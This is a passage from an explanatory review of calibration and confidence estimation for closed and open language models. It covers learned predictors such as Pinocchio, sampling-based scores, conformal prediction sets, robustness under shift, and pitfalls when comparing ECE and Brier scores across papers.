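Pinocchio extends APRICOT's approach by training a single predictor on answers from several models. Hayes and colleagues collected 32,419 answers from Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Kimi 3 and Qwen3.5. The questions came from 20 benchmarks, 11 of which include images. Hayes and colleagues favoured benchmarks on which strong models are right 20% to 80% of the time, because these models make few mistakes on easy benchmarks.

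The predictor is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-8B. It takes as input the question, the answer, and the names of the benchmark and the model that answered. The confidence score comes from the probabilities it assigns to two tokens, which stand for "incorrect" and "correct". This method requires token probabilities from the predictor but only text from the closed model.

The table shows the results on 1,953 answers to questions that Pinocchio was not trained on. Hayes and colleagues fitted the corrections for stated confidence on half of the labelled answers.

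| | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, raw | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence, Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.034 |
| Stated confidence, isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
| GPT-5-mini as a judge | 0.532 | 0.257 | 0.110 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

Pinocchio's ECE is much lower than that of raw stated confidence, but about three times as high as after Platt scaling and twelve times as high as after isotonic regression. However, the corrected scores have a Brier score of only 0.23, slightly better than the 0.25 or so that would come from giving every answer a confidence of 0.53, the approximate share of answers that were right. Pinocchio is better at ranking answers, so it would be much more useful to someone deciding which ones to check.

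Hayes and colleagues give model-by-model comparisons of Pinocchio with stated confidence only for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, Pinocchio had an AUROC of 0.852 and an ECE of about 0.14, but without matching results for stated confidence, the size of its advantage on these two models is unknown.

To check that Pinocchio does more than recognise hard questions, Hayes and colleagues selected 397 questions that some models got right and others got wrong. Pinocchio's AUROC within each question averaged 0.726, compared with 0.5 for a predictor that ignored the answers. Adding or removing words such as "maybe" changed its overall AUROC by less than 0.02, so Pinocchio does not depend much on how confident an answer sounds.

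Pinocchio's AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.813 when it wasn't given the names of the benchmark and the model. Questions from real users don't come from a named benchmark, so the lower figure is probably a better guide to its performance in practice. Even with the names, Pinocchio could automatically accept only 27% to 35% of answers, depending on the model, if 90% of the accepted answers had to be right.

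The released version has 0.8 billion parameters and accepts only text, but it ranks text answers about as well as the larger version. The amount of training data mattered much more than the size of the predictor.

### Repeated answers to hard questions

Hayes and colleagues also compared Pinocchio with sampling, using 700 hard questions and ten answers to each from Llama-3.1-8B. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.476 and self-consistency, the share of answers with the same meaning, had 0.477, both close to chance. Drawing 40 answers instead of ten made no difference. Pinocchio reached 0.811 on the same questions.

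This is weak evidence about closed models, because Llama-3.1-8B is a small open model that got only 21% of these questions right. It may often have repeated the same mistake. Results were only a little better for the larger open models Granite-4.1-30B and Devstral-2-24B, where the best sampling methods had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.59. Hayes and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.489 for semantic entropy on one closed model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

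Part of the problem may be the software that groups answers by meaning. It was trained on pairs of short sentences and works poorly on several paragraphs of reasoning. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.740 with the same software. Sampling also did better than Pinocchio on some benchmarks with short answers. On mathematics olympiad problems, a method that rewords the question before each sample had an AUROC of 0.876, compared with Pinocchio's 0.783. These results are a reason to compare extracted final answers instead of whole replies, and they suggest that sampling can work on some kinds of hard questions.

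### A classifier for one set of questions

A single classifier can also combine stated confidence, repeated answers and labelled questions. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) train one for each combination of model and dataset. For each new question, they find the 20 most similar labelled questions and record which of them the model got right. The classifier combines this record with the model's stated confidence and several measures of how much 20 sampled answers vary. It is either a logistic regression, which is Platt scaling with more than one input, or a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

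The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 on multiple-choice commonsense questions, real Google searches, school science questions and the hard factual questions of SimpleQA.

| | AUROC: stated | AUROC: sampling | AUROC: classifier | ECE: stated | ECE: stated, temperature-scaled | ECE: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.770 | 0.069 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| Google searches | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.774 | 0.322 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
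| School science | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.911 | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| SimpleQA | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.325 | 0.183 | 0.040 |

Across GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions, the classifier had the highest AUROC in 11 of 12 cases, but it beat the better of stated confidence and sampling by at most about 0.07. For calibration alone, the classifier was often unnecessary, since temperature scaling of the stated confidence gave a lower ECE in five cases and the same ECE in one. Temperature scaling did badly on SimpleQA, possibly because it cannot lower a score from above 0.5 to below it.

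Sampling accounts for much of the classifier's ranking ability on SimpleQA. Without the 20 extra answers, its AUROC for GPT-4.1 fell from 0.782 to 0.667. On school science questions it fell only from 0.911 to 0.894, so users can skip sampling for some kinds of question.

Mbacke and colleagues also ran APRICOT with its default settings and got AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.54, far below what Ulmer and colleagues had reported. On school science, its ECE for GPT-4.1 was 0.966, so its confidence was almost as far from the model's accuracy as possible. An error that large looks more like failed training than a limit of the method, and Mbacke and colleagues say that tuning would probably help. Still, the results show that users can't trust the scores from a downloaded training recipe without testing them.

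### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of a single answer with a probability. The user chooses an error rate α, and the method guarantees that the sets contain the right answer at least 1 − α of the time. The guarantee holds however poor the confidence score is, though a poor score makes the sets larger.

Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, adapt the method to models that return only text. In its simplest form, it has five steps:

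1. Draw, say, 20 answers to each of n labelled questions.
2. Give every distinct answer a score of 1 minus its share of the samples, so that rarer answers have higher scores.
3. Record the score of the correct answer to each question. If it never appeared, record infinity.
4. Sort the recorded scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
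5. For a new question, draw 20 answers and return every distinct answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose there are 99 labelled questions and α is 0.2. The threshold is the 80th lowest score. If that is 0.85, the set for a new question includes every answer that makes up at least 15% of the samples. If 20 samples split 12/6/2 among three answers, the set contains the first two.

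If the samples lack the correct answer for 20 or more of the 99 labelled questions, the threshold is infinite, and the set must include every possible answer, even those the model never gave. Conformal prediction therefore cannot usefully guarantee 80% coverage when the samples contain the correct answer for only 70% of questions.

With 20 samples, many answers appear equally often and so get the same score, which means they can only be accepted or rejected together. Su and colleagues reduce these ties by raising the score when the samples vary more and lowering it when an answer resembles the most common one. In a test on trivia questions, this cut the average set from nearly 6.5 answers to 4.27 at an error rate of 0.2.

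Su and colleagues tested the full method on open models, treating them as if they returned only text. With Llama-2-13B on TriviaQA and a target error rate of 0.2, the answer sets contained the right answer 80.1% of the time. They held 2.19 answers on average, compared with 2.25 for the best method that used token probabilities. On a dataset of search-engine questions with a target error rate of 0.35, the text-only sets were larger, at 5.33 answers compared with 4.54. The researchers could not afford to test closed models such as GPT-4.

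The guarantee is an average over all questions. If half of a user's questions are about history and half about law, an 80% guarantee is met even when the sets contain the right answer 95% of the time in history and 65% in law. The guarantee also assumes that the labelled questions and the new ones come from the same source, and that the model answers both in the same way.

### When the questions or the model change

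All these methods fit a correction to a particular model's answers on particular questions, and even a simple correction can fail on a different task. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the best temperature for Claude 3 Sonnet was 0.64 on film reviews and 1.67 on requests to a voice assistant. For a choice between two options, a temperature of 0.64 changes a stated confidence of 0.9 to 0.97, while 1.67 changes it to 0.79. Using the film-review temperature on the voice-assistant requests would have raised scores that were already too high.

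Surrogate probabilities stop helping when the same questions are no longer hard for both the closed model and the open one. Mbacke and colleagues' classifier needs labelled questions similar to those it scores, which an entirely new topic would lack. Ulmer and colleagues warn that APRICOT may do badly on unfamiliar questions, but did not measure how badly.

Hayes and colleagues tested Pinocchio on thirteen models that it had not trained on, and its ranking held up fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.814. One of these models, GPT-6 Astra, came out after the training, and Pinocchio's AUROC on 380 of its answers was 0.804. This performance depended on the variety of the training data. When they trained Pinocchio on only the four strongest models, its average AUROC on eleven unseen models was 0.649.

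Pinocchio also ranked answers well on benchmarks left out of training, with an AUROC of 0.875, but less well when an entire subject area was missing. On new models, calibration worsened more than ranking, with an ECE of 0.259 on unseen open models. About 100 new labels removed most of the calibration error in both cases, but could not restore the ranking performance lost on new subjects.

Conformal prediction can lose its guarantee even when the questions stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrates models while they answer alone, then shows them other AI agents' answers. When the other agents all gave the same wrong answer, the share of prediction sets containing the right answer fell from 90% to 74%.

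Some changes do less harm. In a test of detecting false statements by language models, *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) changed the mix of question types. Standard conformal prediction still came close to its target on average, though its results varied more than those of an adapted method. When the new questions come from a different subject, *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to the labelled questions that most resemble them. This improved coverage on questions derived from MMLU. The method needs no new labels, but it needs enough new questions to estimate how they differ from the old ones.

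When the model version changes, the user can keep the labelled questions but has to collect and grade new answers. A small test can show whether the old correction still works. If conformal sets designed to contain the right answer 90% of the time still do so, then between 84 and 96 sets will contain it in about 95% of 100-question tests. A count of 74, matching the 74% coverage in the experiment with other agents, would be a clear sign that the user needs to recalibrate.

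## Comparing closed models with open ones

Someone choosing between a closed model and an open one may want to know which model's confidence is more reliable. The comparison is easily distorted because researchers can measure the open model with methods that the closed one doesn't allow, and because the two models usually differ in accuracy. A fair test first treats both models as if they returned only text, then uses the open model's probabilities to find out what is lost by relying on text alone.

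### A fair procedure

The text-only test has six steps:

1. Ask both models the same questions, preferably ones that neither can have memorised.
2. Use the same wording for every prompt, including the request for confidence.
3. Draw the same number of answers to each question.
4. Use the same temperature and the same limits on sampling, as far as the closed model's interface allows.
5. Grade all answers by the same rule, without telling the grader which model wrote them.
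6. Decide in advance how to treat refusals and unreadable replies, and do the same for both models.

Identical prompts can reach the models in different forms because software wraps each message in a chat template. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) lists what the templates of its open models add. Qwen2.5's template inserts a sentence with the model's name and maker, Ministral 3's inserts a long set of default instructions, and the Llama 3 and Mistral-7B templates insert no such text. The provider of a closed model may add instructions that users never see.

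Such differences can affect accuracy. In *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave the Llama 2 chat models multiple-choice questions with and without the chat format. The two smaller chat models were more accurate than their base versions without the format but less accurate with it. A researcher can't see a closed model's hidden instructions, but can check whether the open model's results depend on its chat format.

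A comparison has to use the same number of samples for the closed model and the open one, because more samples usually lower the measured calibration error. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) measured confidence in six models by the agreement among their sampled answers. The models' calibration error fell from 0.436 with 4 answers per question to 0.339 with 16. A closed model sampled 4 times would therefore look worse than an equally well-calibrated open model sampled 16 times.

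If the closed model doesn't allow a custom temperature, the researcher can run the open model at several temperatures and check whether the conclusion changes. The researcher should also have both models reason before answering, or have neither do so.

How researchers treat unreadable replies affects sample consistency. Suppose 20 replies contain 12 for answer A, 4 for answer B and 4 that the software cannot read. Agreement is 12/20 = 0.60 if the unreadable replies count as disagreement and 12/16 = 0.75 if they are dropped. Dropping replies can also change which questions remain. When Kim and Kang asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, Llama-3-8B often left out the label before the number, and they could keep only 26% of its replies, compared with at least 99% for each of the other four models. A comparison should report the share of replies kept for each model, along with results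 for the questions that both models answered readably.

Tian and colleagues followed much of this procedure with the open model Llama-2-70B-Chat in their study of stated confidence. They estimated the model's answer frequencies from ten samples, as they did for the closed models, although they could have read its probabilities. The table shows their results on TriviaQA. The last two rows give the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, where higher is better.

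| | Llama-2-70B-Chat | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten samples | 0.151 | 0.140 | 0.078 |
| ECE, one stated guess | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.024 |
| Area, ten samples | 0.865 | 0.869 | 0.950 |
| Area, one stated guess | 0.793 | 0.879 | 0.937 |

Llama was almost as good as GPT-3.5-turbo for choosing which answers to accept when confidence was measured by sampling, but much worse when stated confidence was used. A fair comparison needs both methods, because a study with only one could have reported either a tie or a clear win for the closed model.

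A difference between two models also needs a margin of error. Because both models answer the same questions, the researcher can use a paired bootstrap. The researcher draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the models. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form an interval. If the interval includes zero, the test has not shown which model is better. Kim and Kang use this method to compare two kinds of confidence on the same answers.

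### What the missing probabilities cost

To measure the effect of the restriction, the researcher needs a second set of results for the open model, based on its probabilities. The difference between the open model's two sets of results is the estimated effect. The effect may be different for the closed model, but nobody outside the provider can check this.

Ye and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the open model Qwen-72B. They took 10,000 questions from MMLU and added "I don't know" and "None of the above" to the four options of each. They used half of the questions to set the threshold for conformal prediction, which returns a set of options meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. For the closed models, they sampled 50 answers to each question and used the frequency of each option as its probability. They tested Qwen-72B both with this sampling method and with its actual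 probabilities.

| | Accuracy | Average options per set | Sets containing the right option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 50 samples | 81.75% | 1.65 | 90.41% |
| GPT-3.5, 50 samples | 62.99% | 3.05 | 89.98% |
| Qwen-72B, 50 samples | 70.29% | 2.43 | 90.54% |
| Qwen-72B, probabilities | 73.55% | 2.33 | 93.34% |

The sets built from probabilities were slightly smaller and contained the right option more often. The difference in size therefore understates the benefit of using probabilities, since those sets could have been even smaller if they had contained the right option only 90.54% of the time.

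Sampling does worse partly because it misses unlikely options. An option with a probability of 2% has a 36% chance of never appearing in 50 samples, and the method then can't tell it apart from other options that never appeared. Sampling can also put the wrong option first. If the two leading options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the less likely one comes out ahead in about 24% of sets of 50 samples, with ties broken at random. If the probabilities are well calibrated, each switch lowers the chance of being right by 10 percentage points, so the average loss on such a question is 2.4 points. Most questions have a wider gap between the top two options, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain the whole drop of 3.3 points. Differences in how the software drew or read the sampled answers may account for the rest.

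Ye and colleagues conclude that sampling approximates the probabilities well. The differences between the two methods are small, but large enough to distort a comparison between models. Qwen-72B leads GPT-3.5 by 7.3 points when both use samples, and by 10.6 points when Qwen-72B uses probabilities and GPT-3.5 uses samples. Nearly a third of the larger lead therefore comes from Qwen-72B's access to probabilities.

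Xiong and colleagues tested how much token probabilities help, using GPT-3, a closed model that returned them at the time. They compared the confidence it stated in one reply with several measures based on those probabilities. They describe the gap as narrow, "0.522 to 0.605 in AUROC", but the two figures seem to come from different averages. The 0.522 for stated confidence matches the average over two prompts, while the 0.605 for token probabilities matches the average for only one of them. The table lists the prompts separately, with each AUROC averaged over the paper's results for five sets of questions.

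| | Several guesses per reply | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.542 | 0.503 |
| Average token probability of the reply | 0.605 | 0.556 |
| Probability of the answer's own tokens | 0.625 | 0.554 |

Within each prompt, token probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.08. The choice of measure matters even more for calibration. When GPT-3 wrote out its reasoning on GSM8K, the probability of the whole reply was so close to zero that its ECE, 0.523, equaled the model's accuracy.

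Stated confidence from a single reply is a weak text-only method, however, and agreement among repeated answers can do better than token probabilities. Lyu and colleagues compared agreement among 40 samples with the average token probability for five open models. Agreement had the better Brier score in all 45 combinations of model and dataset. For LLaMA-70B, agreement averaged 0.154 and token probability 0.252. Matta and colleagues got a similar result with an open reasoning model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, on the hard factual questions of SimpleQA. Agreement among 16 answers had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.596 for P(True).

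These results don't contradict those of Ye and colleagues, who used both samples and probabilities to measure the chance that the model chooses each option. For that purpose, exact values are better than estimates from 50 samples. But in long replies, token probabilities measure how likely the wording is rather than how likely the answer is, so samples can be more useful, although they require many requests instead of one.

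### Where the probability is read

The estimated loss from not having output probabilities also depends on which text comes before the answer when the researcher reads its probability. Kim and Kang tested this on 20 combinations of five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, and four sets of questions. Each model gave a short answer and stated its confidence in it. Kim and Kang then placed the same answer after different texts and read its token probability each time, keeping the stated confidence and the grade fixed.

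| Text before the answer | AUROC of token probability | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|
| The question, then "Answer:" | 0.568 | 0.149 |
| The question, with "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply | 0.549 | 0.185 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 | 0.562 |
| The original prompt, which asked for a guess and its probability | 0.757 | 0.732 |

Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout. It separated right answers from wrong ones clearly better than token probability did after the bare question, but less well after the original prompt. A researcher who used only the bare question would conclude that nothing is lost when a model doesn't provide token probabilities.

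Kim and Kang compare the size of this effect with the gap between the two kinds of confidence. With the bare question, stated confidence and token probability differed in ECE by an average of 0.304, and switching to the original prompt changed that difference by an average of 0.287. For AUROC, the average difference was 0.145 and the average change was 0.189. On each measure, the switch changed which kind of confidence was better in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only changes that the margins of error supported.

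Most of the effect came from the instruction to give a short guess. Moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the model's reply changed little. A likely reason is that a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so a one-word reply gets a low probability even when it is correct.

The effect was just as large in open models with up to 72 billion parameters. It was small for four of the five main models when they chose a lettered option, but it remained large for Qwen3.5-9B. Multiple-choice tests like that of Ye and colleagues are therefore less prone to the problem, but it can still affect them.

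If a model is to judge its own answers, Kim and Kang recommend reading the probability after the prompt that produced the answer. This is also the fairest choice for comparisons with a closed model, because interfaces that return token probabilities usually give them only for text the model has just written. The user can't get them for a finished answer placed after another prompt. Kim and Kang did not test closed models. They list Lyu and colleagues among the researchers who don't say in which context they read token probabilities, which adds some doubt to the comparison of 0.154 with 0.252 for LLaMA-70B.

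### Separating calibration from accuracy

Even when two models use the same text-only method, the more accurate one tends to have the better Brier score. Lyu and colleagues' results show how much accuracy affects the score, because they tested three closed and five open models with the same prompts, temperature and number of samples.

The Brier scores and ECEs in the table are the ones they report when agreement among 40 samples is used as the confidence. The accuracies are averages of the figures they report for five prompting styles. The other two columns are calculated from those accuracies. If a model answers a fraction a of questions correctly, giving every answer a confidence of a produces a Brier score of a × (1 − a). The improvement is the percentage by which using agreement lowers that score.

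| | Accuracy | Brier score | Same confidence for every answer | Improvement | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | | | | | |
| Codex | 75.2% | 0.151 | 0.186 | 19% | 0.117 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.9% | 0.221 | 0.193 | −15% | 0.205 |
| GPT-4 | 86.0% | 0.119 | 0.120 | 1% | 0.115 |
| **Open** | | | | | |
| LLaMA-7B | 48.0% | 0.232 | 0.250 | 7% | 0.179 |
| LLaMA-13B | 57.5% | 0.204 | 0.244 | 17% | 0.153 |
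| LLaMA-70B | 72.8% | 0.154 | 0.198 | 22% | 0.118 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.6% | 0.183 | 0.229 | 20% | 0.144 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 58.1% | 0.216 | 0.243 | 11% | 0.174 |

GPT-4's low Brier score mostly reflects its accuracy. LLaMA-70B has a worse Brier score, but it is 22% better than the score a constant confidence would give. GPT-4, Codex and LLaMA-70B also have nearly equal expected calibration errors, between 0.115 and 0.118, which suggests that GPT-4 is not much better calibrated than the other two.

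Lyu and colleagues conclude from the three LLaMA models that larger models are better calibrated. Accuracy explains much of this trend too. From the smallest model to the largest, the Brier score fell by 0.078, while the constant's score fell by about 0.052. The rest of the gain seems real, since the ECE and the improvement over the constant also got better with size.

The choice of consistency score changes some of these comparisons. GPT-3.5-turbo and LLaMA-70B have almost the same accuracy, but GPT-3.5-turbo's Brier score is 0.067 worse with the agreement score and 0.023 worse with the entropy score. The yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA alone account for more than a third of the gap under agreement, with Brier scores of 0.411 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.192 for LLaMA-70B.

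The table uses one constant per model, but accuracy varied between prompting styles and between datasets. A separate constant for each prompting style would lower the scores in that column to 0.177 for Codex, 0.191 for GPT-3.5-turbo, 0.119 for GPT-4 and 0.192 for LLaMA-70B. Separate constants for each dataset would lower them further. For example, if a model gets 100% of one dataset and 72% of another right, for an average of 86%, one constant gives a Brier score of 0.120 and two give 0.101. Lyu and colleagues don't report accuracy by dataset, so the scores with separate constants for each dataset can't be calculated exactly from the paper. Some of the improvement from agreement may come from telling easy datasets from hard ones, which is less useful than telling right answers from wrong ones within a dataset.

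One dataset also has a large effect on GPT-4's average. On CLUTRR, a dataset about family relationships, agreement had a Brier score of 0.443 for GPT-4 and 0.347 for LLaMA-70B. Without CLUTRR, GPT-4's average Brier score would be 0.079. Its ECE on CLUTRR was 0.454, so if it was overconfident throughout, its accuracy there was at most about 55%. Its average accuracy on the other eight datasets would then be at least 90%, and a constant confidence would score 0.090 or less on them, so even without CLUTRR, GPT-4's agreement was at best slightly more informative than a constant.

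The table of accuracies also doesn't specify which answers Lyu and colleagues graded. They take the most frequent of the 40 answers as the model's final answer, but they also list settings for single answers at temperature zero. Majority answers are often more accurate than single ones. If GPT-4's majority answers were right 88% of the time instead of 86%, the constant would score 0.106, which is better than agreement's score.

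ECE also depends on accuracy, especially for stated confidence. Xiong and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 got 28% of GSM8K questions right without written reasoning, with an ECE of 0.66. On business ethics it got 67% right, with an ECE of 0.23. If it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 94% on GSM8K and 90% on business ethics, so nearly all of the difference in ECE came from accuracy. The same effect could explain why LLaMA 2 70B had a higher average ECE than GPT-3.5 in their main test (0.436 against 0.377), even though its AUROC was slightly better (0.564 against 0.551). A comparison should therefore give accuracy next to every ECE or Brier score.

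### Why figures from different papers do not line up

Comparing a closed model's score from one paper with an open model's score from another, instead of testing both models, can mislead because researchers use the name "calibration error" for several different quantities. The usual version uses the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy. Tian and colleagues describe a version that uses squared gaps, and Matta and colleagues average the squared gaps and then take the square root.

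In the earlier example with ten answers, the gap was 0.3 for half of them and 0 for the other half, so the three definitions give these results:

| Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gaps | 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Squared gaps | 0.5 × 0.3² | 0.045 |
| Square root of the average squared gap | √0.045 | 0.21 |

The same answers therefore produce results that differ by a factor of almost five. This makes Tian and colleagues' figures hard to interpret. Their ECE of 0.219 for GPT-4 on SciQ with ten samples means the confidence was typically off by about 22 percentage points if it is an average of absolute gaps, or about 47 points if it is an average of squared gaps.

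How studies group answers matters less. Apart from Tian and colleagues' definition, most differ mainly in the number of groups. For example, Kim and Kang use 10, and Matta and colleagues use 20. When Kim and Kang replaced the usual ECE with three versions that need no fixed groups, the gap between stated confidence and token probability changed by at most 0.027 on average.

Grading can matter much more. Kim and Kang normally accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or the reference contained it. When they required an exact match instead, average accuracy fell from 49% to 39%. With token probabilities read after the bare question, the ECE gap between stated confidence and token probability changed by 0.181. The stricter grading worsened the calibration of stated confidence, which had already been too high, and improved that of token probability, which had mostly been too low.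 With probabilities read after the original prompt, both kinds of confidence were too high, and the gap changed by only 0.005. Tian and colleagues avoided exact matching by using a language model as the grader.

Studies also differ in which replies they exclude. Matta and colleagues exclude refusals and replies that reach the length limit, and Kim and Kang exclude replies without a readable answer and confidence. Either rule can make a model look more accurate and better calibrated if it refuses the questions it is most likely to get wrong.

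Together, these differences can make comparisons between papers misleading. Tian and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.071 for the stated confidence of Llama-2-70B-Chat, and Matta and colleagues report 0.778 for Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking. The newer model's calibration is not necessarily eleven times worse, because the two papers define the error differently and tested the models differently. Llama answered trivia questions and stated its confidence in the same reply, while Qwen answered the much harder SimpleQA and stated its confidence afterwards.

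### What a comparison can claim

A careful comparison can support a statement such as "On these 1,000 questions, in November 2026, with 20 answers per question at the default settings, agreement had an ECE 0.05 lower for model A than for model B." This statement describes the two systems as users receive them, so the closed system includes any hidden instructions and filters that its provider has added. If a hosting company runs the open model, the researcher should name the company, because it may have changed the model.

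Lyu and colleagues' comparison doesn't provide nearly enough evidence to claim that openness itself makes models better or worse calibrated. If we rank their eight models by improvement over a constant, the closed ones come third, seventh and eighth. But all three closed models came from OpenAI and all five open ones from Meta or Mistral, and the models also differed in size, training data and post-training. The bottom two, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, are also the only ones that Lyu and colleagues describe as trained with RLHF. Codex, which is closed but had no RLHF, has results much closer to LLaMA-70B's than to GPT-3.5-turbo's. The ranking fits the hypothesis that post-training harms calibration at least as well as the hypothesis that being closed does, and eight models are too few to separate the two.

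Publishing a model's weights doesn't change the distribution of answers it gives to the same prompts at the same settings, or how often those answers agree. Any link between openness and text-only calibration must therefore come from other differences, such as how the companies that publish weights train their models. Access does change which methods researchers can use, and they can isolate this effect by keeping the model fixed, as Ye and colleagues did with Qwen-72B.
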